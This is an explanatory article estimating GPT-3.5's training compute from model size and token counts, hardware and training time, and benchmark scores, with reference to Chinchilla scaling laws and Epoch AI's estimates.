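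In a network designed like GPT-3, the number of parameters in each layer is about 12 times the square of the width. That gives 1.8 billion per layer at GPT-3's width, or 174 billion across its 96 layers. At the estimated width of 4,096, each layer has only about 0.2 billion, so a model would need roughly 870 layers to reach 175 billion parameters and about 100 to reach even the withdrawn figure of 20 billion. Nobody builds ordinary language models with 870 layers at that width, and a 100-layer model would be unusually narrow for its depth. If the width estimate is right, the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that Finlayson and colleagues tested was almost certainly much smaller than GPT-3, unless it was a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token.

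They tested it in February 2024, almost a year after gpt-3.5-turbo went on sale and about two years after OpenAI finished training the first GPT-3.5 models. They warn that OpenAI may have changed the model's size and design in the meantime, so their result may not apply to the gpt-3.5-turbo of March 2023, let alone text-davinci-003.

Their different tokenizers are also a good reason to think that gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 came from different pretraining runs. Text-davinci-003 uses the vocabulary of the Codex models, while newer models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, use a larger one called cl100k_base, as Durner notes in a blog post that cites OpenAI's developer guide. OpenAI couldn't simply have kept training the old parameters after such a change. It could have replaced the token vectors and retrained the rest, but a new, smaller network seems more likely.

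OpenAI's wording has probably encouraged people to treat text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo as one model. Its index for researchers, as quoted by scuttle.klotz.me, describes the first gpt-3.5-turbo as "an improvement on text-davinci-003, optimized for chat". That could mean a model derived from text-davinci-003, or just a better product sold to the same customers.

Someone who combined a figure of 7 billion parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo with an estimate of 10^24 FLOP for text-davinci-003 would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had trained on 24 trillion tokens, 80 times as many as for GPT-3. For the models built on code-davinci-002, 175 billion parameters remains the best guess, since it fits their name and price and there is no solid evidence against it.

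### The missing token count

OpenAI has not published a token count for GPT-3.5, so the best guide is how much text other laboratories were using at the time. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) lists 300 billion tokens each for GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1, and 270 billion for MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. Developers had been making models larger while keeping the amount of text roughly constant. That changed in March and April 2022, when DeepMind announced Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Google announced PaLM, trained on 780 billion.

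The older habit of increasing model size much faster than training data had a theoretical basis in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper on how a model's loss, or prediction error, depends on its size, data and compute. Its results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. If GPT-3 were scaled up to 10^24 FLOP by this rule, it would have about 410 billion parameters and be trained on about 410 billion tokens. So if GPT-3.5 took 10^24 FLOP and has 175 billion parameters, OpenAI must already have abandoned its own published rule in favour of much more data. That's possible, since its researchers could have found the flaw in the rule before anyone outside did. But it is an extra assumption, and anyone who doubts it has reason to favour a larger model or a lower compute estimate.

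### The compute-optimal rule

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the 2020 advice was far off and that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. In practice, their result means about 20 tokens per parameter, which people call the Chinchilla rule after the model the team built to test it. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, but used about the same compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher.

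They also summarised their results in a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word comes next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows. A fixed compute budget fixes 6ND, so a developer who raises N must lower D. A model is compute-optimal when a small change in N, with D adjusted to stay within the budget, would increase one penalty by as much as it reduces the other.

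The published coefficients were wrong, however. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways, and the formula implied about 70, whereas the other two methods implied 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data for 240 of the models from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again.

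| | E | A | B | α | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The original team averaged the errors across their models when they should have added them. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early, as a lead author later confirmed. Rounding the exponents to two decimal places further worsened the published fit. The corrected formula is consistent with the other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found that about 20 tokens per parameter was nearly optimal on a different text dataset.

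The formula is still widely used, but it isn't exact. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version whose predictions are mostly closer to the measured losses. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the original fits poorly when a model trains on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Token counts for a 175-billion-parameter model

With N fixed at 175 billion, each trillion tokens costs 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

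| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | GPT-3 |
| 0.95 trillion | 5.4 | 1.0 × 10^24 | a little more text than PaLM |
| 2.46 trillion | 14 | 2.6 × 10^24 | roughly all the text DeepMind had collected |
| 3.5 trillion | 20 | 3.7 × 10^24 | the compute-optimal amount |

If OpenAI continued GPT-3's pretraining instead of starting from scratch, the token counts include the 300 billion that GPT-3 had already seen.

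The comparison in the third row uses a calculated size for DeepMind's text collection. Hoffmann and colleagues report what share of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens came from each part of the collection, and how many times the model went through that part. For example, books supplied 30% of the tokens, or 420 billion, in 0.75 of a pass, so the collection held about 560 billion tokens of books. The parts add up to about 2.35 trillion tokens, close to the 2.49 trillion in the collection behind LaMDA-PT. Two well-funded laboratories therefore had about 2.4 trillion tokens each around the time OpenAI was training GPT-3.5.

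This makes the second row quite plausible. OpenAI would have needed about three times as much text as for GPT-3, and it had since collected newer web pages and a lot of code. The third row, which corresponds to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.578 × 10^24 FLOP, is less plausible. It would have required about 75% more tokens than Chinchilla, and OpenAI finished the run before DeepMind published its argument for using so much data. The fourth row would have required either a much larger collection than DeepMind's or a lot of repeated text. A total between 3 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP seems more likely than anything higher based on the token evidence alone, but this assumes that OpenAI was not far ahead of its competitors in gathering text, which outsiders can't check.

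The fourth row gives GPT-3.5's training compute only if OpenAI trained the model compute-optimally, and it would be a mistake to assume that it did. Hoffmann and colleagues published their rule in the same month that the first GPT-3.5 models went on sale. Missing the optimum also wastes little compute. With the corrected coefficients, the optimal model for 10^24 FLOP has about 96 billion parameters and is trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. A model with 175 billion parameters trained on 0.95 trillion tokens would match an optimal model trained with about 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI would have wasted only about 12% of its compute, which it may have preferred to changing a design that already worked.

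Hoffmann and colleagues estimate the optimal compute for a 175-billion-parameter model using three methods. Two of them give between 3.85 × 10^24 and 4.54 × 10^24 FLOP. For the third, which uses the faulty formula, an appendix lists 12 trillion tokens and 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. But six times 175 billion parameters times 12 trillion tokens is 1.26 × 10^25, so the printed exponent is almost certainly a misprint, and the value doesn't support an estimate of about 10^24.

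### Could a 20-billion-parameter model have reached 10^24?

Some readers of the CodeFusion table applied its smaller figure, 20 billion parameters, to GPT-3.5 as a whole. Training a model of that size takes 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 8.3 trillion tokens, or over 400 tokens per parameter.

Such a run would look ordinary now. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens in 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion. Developers deliberately use more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because the rule minimises loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more data.

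Training on 8.3 trillion tokens was much less plausible in early 2022. That is six times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, more than ten times what Google used for PaLM, and about three and a half times DeepMind's whole text collection. OpenAI would have had to gather far more text than its rivals or repeat the same text several times, for little gain in quality. By the corrected formula, the model would only match an optimal one trained with about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half as much compute. The formula is unreliable this far from 20 tokens per parameter, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. ChatGPT had also not been released, so OpenAI did not yet know that demand would be large enough to justify such a trade.

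If gpt-3.5-turbo did have 20 billion parameters, a lower training compute total is more likely than an enormous dataset. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, would have taken 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about half of GPT-3's compute, which is plausible because a later and better model can use less compute than an earlier one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All of this assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network that sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no computation for that token, so N in the 6ND rule must be the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token passes through. Epoch AI instructs contributors to its database to count parameters this way.

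Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, instead of only the active ones, can greatly overstate its training compute. DBRX, which Databricks released in 2024, has 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives an estimate of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 132 billion gives 9.5 × 10^24, almost four times as much. Token estimates are also harder for these models, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models, and it doesn't automatically apply to either count.

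Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of about 7 billion parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo refers to active parameters, and they point out that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts. Prices are also limited as evidence of the total, because the arithmetic needed to produce each token depends on the active parameters.

There is no public evidence that code-davinci-002 was a mixture-of-experts model, and GPT-3 was dense. But the technique was available, as Google had described mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021. If code-davinci-002 had 175 billion parameters in total and used a quarter of them for each token, as xAI's Grok-1 does, training it on 0.95 trillion tokens would have taken only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

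## Estimating compute from chips and training time

Researchers can also estimate training compute from the machines that did the work, without knowing the parameter count or the token count. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't complicate this method, because N never enters the calculation. The formula is:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

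The peak is the chip's highest speed under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI estimates utilization at around 30% to 50% for large training runs.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day). A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations (FLOP) per second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization. The estimate is therefore 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

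A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's A100, the likely chip for GPT-3.5, peaks at 19.5 teraFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 312 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from early 2023. Choosing the wrong format would change an estimate by a factor of 16. The 16-bit figure is a fairly safe choice for GPT-3.5, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers.

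### Checking the formula on documented runs

PaLM is a good test because Google published the model's size and token count as well as its hardware details. Google ran 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 of them for another 336 hours, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. Each chip peaks at 275 teraFLOP/s, and Google reported 46.2% utilization, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

But the total in *Compute-intensive models* is 2.53 × 10^24, exactly the result of the 6ND rule. The hardware formula's result is 52% too high, even though Google published every input except the chip's peak speed, which is also public. The two methods would agree if utilization averaged about 30% over all the logged hours. Google presumably measured its 46.2% utilization while training was running normally, but the logged hours also include restarts and other interruptions.

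Google also published a higher utilization figure for PaLM, 57.8%, which includes repeated work. Chips often lack the memory to store every intermediate result of the forward pass, so the training program discards some and calculates them again during the backward pass. The 6ND rule excludes this repeated work. Using 57.8% in the formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the 6ND figure.

Meta's OPT-175B is a closer comparison for GPT-3.5. It has 175 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on A100s in Microsoft's Azure cloud between November 2021 and January 2022, around the time OpenAI was finishing GPT-3.5. Lockwood reports in *OPT-175B* that each chip ran at 147 teraFLOP/s, 47% of its peak, and that training took a total of 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, Meta's 992 chips (1,024 according to another source) would have finished in about 34 days. The run took 56 days by one account and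 63 by the calendar, so utilization averaged only 25% to 29% over the run. If the total includes repeated operations, the useful share was even lower.

An estimate based on calendar days should use a utilization of around 30%, even if the developer reports a much higher figure for periods when training runs normally.

### Why Epoch AI prefers to count operations

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. Even a published utilization figure can be misleading, as in the case of PaLM. Developers know the model's size and the amount of data exactly and often publish them, but rarely publish how many hours they lost to failures.

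The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, calling them the "hardware-based approach" and the "architecture-based approach", and requires estimates to be accurate within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The PaLM calculation above would miss that margin. A developer could make a more accurate estimate because it has logs of when the chips were training.

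Epoch AI prefers to count operations, but its reason doesn't apply to GPT-3.5 because outsiders don't know the token count. Hardware can also leave evidence that a developer can't easily hide. For GPT-4.5, a much larger OpenAI model released in 2025, Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. It relied partly on satellite images of a data center to estimate that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. Nobody has published comparable evidence for GPT-3.5.

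### Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3.5

Epoch AI's entry for GPT-3.5 gives a speculative figure of 2.578 × 10^24 FLOP and lists the 40 GB A100 as the training hardware. The number of chips is blank both in the entry and in Epoch AI's separate table of how many chips developers used for each model. The entry doesn't explain the calculation but links to a notebook for it. The calculation below is a reconstruction made without using the notebook, and Epoch AI may have reached its figure another way.

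Suppose OpenAI used 10,000 A100s at 35% utilization. Together they would perform 10,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.35, or about 1.09 × 10^18, operations per second, which is 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP per day. They would take about 11 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 27 days to reach Epoch AI's figure.

Many other combinations of chip count and training time give the same total. At the same utilization, 5,000 chips would reach 2.578 × 10^24 FLOP in 55 days, and 25,000 chips would reach it in 11. The four digits in Epoch AI's figure therefore don't indicate how precise it is.

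The next table starts from 10,000 chips, 27 days and 35% utilization, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Training compute (FLOP) | High total divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 25% to 45% | 1.8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| Number of A100s | 4,480 to 25,000 | 1.1 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^24 | 5.6 |
| Days of training | 10 to 60 | 9.4 × 10^23 to 5.7 × 10^24 | 6.0 |

Microsoft and Nvidia used the lower chip count for MT-NLG in 2021, and the higher one is Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Sixty days is about how long the PaLM and OPT-175B runs lasted. Ten days is a guess at the shortest run that would have been worth doing.

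The number of chips and the length of the run matter about equally, and each matters far more than utilization. If all three inputs are at the low end, the total is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3's. If all three are at the high end, it is 1.8 × 10^25, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Neither extreme is likely, but without better evidence about the chips or the dates, the formula can't narrow the range much.

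Epoch AI uses its GPT-3.5 figure as one of the reference points for estimating the training compute of xAI's Grok-1, because xAI had said that Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5 and other models "in its compute class". An error in the GPT-3.5 figure could therefore carry over to the Grok-1 estimate, and agreement between the two would not confirm either.

### What Microsoft has disclosed about the cluster

The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a supercomputer that Microsoft announced in May 2020, which may be the wrong machine for this estimate. Microsoft built it exclusively for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training, but did not say which model of GPU. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs in "part of" a Microsoft cluster, and many people assume that cluster was this supercomputer.

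If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 V100s at 35% utilization, reaching 10^24 FLOP would have taken 26 days instead of the 11 days it would take on A100s, and reaching Epoch AI's figure would have taken 68 days. But OpenAI said GPT-3.5 was the first test of a newly designed supercomputer, so A100s are much more likely.

The best information about the newer machine dates from March 2023. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that Microsoft had connected tens of thousands of A100s for OpenAI. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, said the company had started building the supercomputer behind ChatGPT "a couple of years ago", which suggests that work began in early 2021. Microsoft said in a separate article that it had been adding capacity to the clusters in steps.

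By March 2023 Microsoft had therefore been expanding the machine for about two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 less than halfway through that period, probably on a smaller cluster than the one Microsoft later described. OpenAI may also have used only part of the cluster, since Microsoft described tens of thousands of chips but training jobs that "span thousands of GPUs". Ten thousand chips is a reasonable guess for GPT-3.5, but no direct evidence supports it.

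The known dates only loosely limit how long the run lasted. The training data goes up to June 2021, and OpenAI finished training by early 2022, which leaves up to about eight months. If 10,000 A100s had run for all of that time at 35% utilization, the total would have been about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-4.

### The same method applied to GPT-4

The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP also comes from hardware. OpenAI has not confirmed the number of chips or the length of the run, so Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports. Patel and Wong (2023) published such details in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, and wrote that they had gathered information from many sources. Epoch AI's entry lists 25,000 A100s, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives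 a training time of 90 to 100 days. Combined with the compute estimate, these figures imply utilization of 31% to 35%.

SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters* later gave nearly the same total and the same number of days, but with about 20,000 A100s, which would require utilization of 40% to 44%. Combining the later chip count with the earlier utilization would give about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth less than either version. An estimate based on leaks therefore needs to take all its inputs from the same account, because mixing accounts can make it wrong even when each account is consistent.

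Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 5.4. GPT-3.5's chip count and training time have not been published or even leaked, so its interval should be wider than GPT-4's, although Epoch labels both estimates "Speculative".

The method can be far off when its inputs are guesses. *GPT-4 Predictions*, written before GPT-4 came out, assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s running for one to six months at 160 teraFLOP/s each. The median result was 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three quarters of the results were below 9.7 × 10^24. Epoch AI's later estimate is almost four times the median.

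Most of the difference comes from the number of chips. The forecast's median cluster had about 5,500, and 25,000 is 4.5 times as many. The run was also about 30% longer than the forecast's middle value. The forecast assumed about 50% utilization, when the true figure was probably closer to a third, and this partly offset the two underestimates. A reader warned in a comment on the post that OpenAI's cluster had grown a great deal since 2020 and might well have more than 15,000 chips. The same problem affects estimates of GPT-3.5's compute, because the cluster was growing and its size at the time is unknown.

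### How long a "test run" might last

OpenAI's description of GPT-3.5 as a "test run" suggests that its training took less time than GPT-4's, but not necessarily only a few days. A Microsoft manager said that the hard part of these jobs was keeping thousands of chips working together "for weeks on end", and a test of that has to last long enough for rare failures to appear. OpenAI also sold the resulting model, so it had a reason to keep training after it had shown that the system worked.

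This makes a very short run on a very large cluster less likely. The GPT-4 run averaged about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP per day. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on the whole GPT-4 cluster at that rate, it would have reached 10^24 FLOP in under five days and Epoch AI's figure in about twelve. A total near 10^24 is therefore more plausible if the cluster was smaller at that stage or OpenAI used only part of it.

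Two to four weeks seems plausible for a test run that also had to produce a working product. At 35% utilization, 10,000 A100s would perform 1.3 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, and 4,480 would perform 5.9 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24. A new system with unfixed bugs may also have lost more time than usual. At OPT-175B's average utilization of about 28%, these totals would be a fifth lower. Epoch AI's figure is at the top of the range for the larger cluster, while 10^24 FLOP is within the range for the smaller one.

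## Working back from test scores to compute

GPT-3.5's test scores are public, unlike its token count and the number of chips OpenAI used to train it. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so researchers can estimate GPT-3.5's compute from how much other developers used to reach the same scores. This method, called benchmark imputation, gives a result near 10^24 FLOP, but the result can change by a factor of three or more depending on which models they compare it with.

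### The procedure

Epoch AI describes the method in its guide to estimation, and has used it for closed models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many tests, including models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, plot score against the logarithm of training compute and fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid.
3. Read the curve backwards for the model with unknown compute, by finding the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score.
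4. Take the median of the results from the different tests.
5. Check the method by hiding a model with known compute, estimating it from the others and comparing the two figures.

The curve has an S shape because a score can't go above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls far below what guessing would achieve. Epoch AI bases its use of sigmoids on David Owen's study *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) cite Owen in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they note that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Estimating compute from a score is unreliable at both flat ends, where a one-point difference can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

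For a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, a simple version of the curve is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀F)), where s = (score − 25%) / 75%

F is the training compute, and a and b are the two numbers to fit. Solving for F gives:

log₁₀F = (ln(s / (1 − s)) − a) / b

Epoch AI tested its own version of the method on models from 2024 and found its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Near 10^24 FLOP, the range relevant to GPT-3.5, the method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6 (4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24) and underestimated that of the smallest Llama 3 model by a factor of two.

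That accuracy came from a favourable set of comparisons. Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because it expected the closed models it was estimating to be efficient too. GPT-3.5 is about two years older, and few models from its time have both published scores and known compute.

### GPT-3.5 on MMLU

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is the best test for a calculation by hand because many developers report it. OpenAI reports a score of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 when the prompt includes five solved examples. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 68.9% for Meta's Llama 2 70B under the same condition and quotes 69.3% for PaLM from Google's paper. Hoffmann and colleagues report 67.5% for Chinchilla in their paper's abstract and 67.6% in the main text.

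The Llama 2 family is a convenient reference because Meta trained all four sizes on 2 trillion tokens in much the same way. The models have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, so by the 6ND rule training them took between 8.4 × 10^22 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Their MMLU scores are 45.3%, 54.8%, 62.6% and 68.9%. Fitting the curve above to these four points gives b = 1.28, and the fitted curve is halfway between guessing and a perfect score at 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

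GPT-3.5's score of 70.0% corresponds to s = 0.6, and ln(0.6 / 0.4) is 0.405. Dividing this by 1.28 gives a compute estimate 0.32 orders of magnitude above the halfway mark, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Researchers can test the same curve on two later models with similar scores and known compute. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 69% for phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 69.4% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

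| Model | Year | MMLU | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute implied by the Llama 2 curve (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 69% | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 67.5% | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 69.4% | 7.2 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 68.9% | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 69.3% | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
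| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 70.0% | unknown | 8.6 × 10^23 |

The models in the table with known training compute score within two points of each other, but PaLM used 34 times as much compute as phi-3-mini. The curve's compute estimates are close for Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B, about three times too low for PaLM, and ten times too high for phi-3-mini.

Chinchilla and PaLM are the fairest comparisons because their developers announced them within weeks of the first GPT-3.5 models. Their training compute still differs by a factor of 4.3. The midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the MMLU evidence reasonably supports an estimate of "about 10^24" if OpenAI's methods were between Google's and DeepMind's in efficiency.

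The estimate also depends on which published score is used. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the predecessor of Llama 2, quotes a score of 77.4% for code-davinci-002 from another paper, 7.4 points above OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5. On the Llama 2 curve, 77.4% corresponds to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the estimate from OpenAI's score. OpenAI's score deserves more weight because it comes from the developer, although the model is listed there only as "GPT-3.5".

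The Llama 3 paper lists gpt-3.5-turbo's MMLU score as 70.7%, which the curve converts to 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as for GPT-3.5. But its width and tokenizer suggest that it is a much smaller network from a separate pretraining run. If so, its actual training compute could be very different, and we couldn't tell from its MMLU score.

### What other tests add

Using many tests reduces the influence of any single test that happens to suit a particular model. PaLM allows a rough check because OpenAI's GPT-4 report and the Llama 2 paper together give PaLM's scores on six tests that OpenAI also ran on GPT-3.5.

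| Test | Subject | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing Python code | 48.1 | 26.2 | +21.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.0 | 69.3 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 57.1 | 56.5 | +0.6 |
| ARC | School science | 85.2 | 85.2 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6 | 85.1 | −3.5 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension and arithmetic | 64.1 | 70.8 | −6.7 |

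HumanEval would make GPT-3.5 look like a far larger training run than PaLM, and DROP would make it look like a smaller one. The HumanEval result is easy to explain, because OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a model meant for programming. The median difference across the six tests is only 0.3 points, so GPT-3.5 was about as capable as PaLM overall. (The number of solved examples in the prompt differed on some tests, including DROP and ARC, so small differences don't mean much.)

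If OpenAI had been as efficient as Google, this would put GPT-3.5's training compute at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.578 × 10^24. This is weak support for Epoch AI's figure, though, because DeepMind came within two points of PaLM on MMLU with less than a quarter of PaLM's compute, and OpenAI might have done the same.

### The PaLM 2 exercise

Even with many tests, score trends may not distinguish between compute totals that differ by a factor of about three. A forecaster's 2023 exercise shows this for PaLM 2. According to a press leak, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens, which is 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Allowing for uncertainty, the forecaster put the equivalent compute-optimal run between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

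The forecaster fitted sigmoids to the scores of the original PaLM and of GPT-3 models of various sizes, using the compute-optimal loss formula to place each model on the horizontal axis. PaLM 2's average performance was close to the trend at both ends of the compute range, slightly above it at one end and slightly below it at the other. The scores were therefore no reason to prefer one total over the other, even though the two totals differ by a factor of 3.6.

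In the same exercise, GPT-4 was on the trend on average, but the average covered only four tests. It did better than expected on ARC and worse on WinoGrande and DROP. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3.5 differs from 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 2.6, which is smaller than the range that the PaLM 2 scores did not narrow.

### Raising scores cheaply

Developers can raise a model's scores without much extra training compute, by fine-tuning it to follow instructions or by writing better prompts. Imputing compute from those higher scores then overestimates the size of the training run.

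Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated training compute a model would have needed to reach its improved score without the improvement, divided by the known compute it was trained with. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performs as well with a new prompt as one trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP does without it, the gain is 5. The 2.35-fold compute saving that Tay and colleagues found for U-PaLM is the same kind of ratio.

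Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning for these improvements usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, and prompting took none. Including a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, and they don't have high confidence in any individual figure.

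The gain also varies enormously between tests. For InstructGPT, the fine-tuned GPT-3, the estimated gain is more than 3,900-fold for following instructions, but many standard language tests show no gain. So an estimate of GPT-3.5's compute based on how well it follows instructions would be almost worthless, while one based on exam questions may be only moderately too high.

Instruction tuning can also raise a model's MMLU score, which inflates the compute estimated from it. According to the LLaMA paper, brief instruction tuning raised LLaMA-65B from 63.4% to 68.9%. On a curve fitted to the four models in that family, this 5.5-point gain corresponds to about 1.5 times the compute. The GPT-4 report lists 75.2% for Flan-PaLM, 5.9 points above the plain PaLM, which corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute on the Llama 2 curve. For GPT-4, however, OpenAI found that the base model and the version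 trained with human feedback did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. If the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI tested had instruction tuning, its compute estimate from MMLU could be too high by a factor of up to about two. Prompting is less of a concern for MMLU, because OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind all used five solved examples.

### Test questions in the training data

Test questions circulate online, and a model that has seen them during training can score well without being more capable. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports that training OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion parameters, on MMLU's practice questions raised its MMLU score from 26.5% to 43.1%, close to the 45.3% of Llama 2 7B. Adding the test questions and answers, along with material from other tests, raised the score to 87.3%, higher than GPT-4's.

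Accidental leakage is usually much milder. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduced new questions intended to be free of leaked material. Gpt-3.5-turbo scored 71.4% on the original test and 58.2% on the new one. But the new questions may be harder, and other models lost about as much. Qwen2-7B, for example, fell from 70.5% to 58.1%.

This comparison matters more for imputation than the size of the fall. If leaked questions raised the reference models' scores as much as the unknown model's, the errors would largely cancel. Gpt-3.5-turbo doesn't appear to have benefited unusually from leaks, which is mildly reassuring about GPT-3.5, although OpenAI trained the two models at different times and probably on different data.

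### Efficiency and the choice of reference models

Training methods improve every year, so a newer model can match an older one with less compute. Imputing the newer model's compute from older models then gives an overestimate. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the other models Epoch AI was estimating. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when answering questions and so may score higher for the same amount of training.

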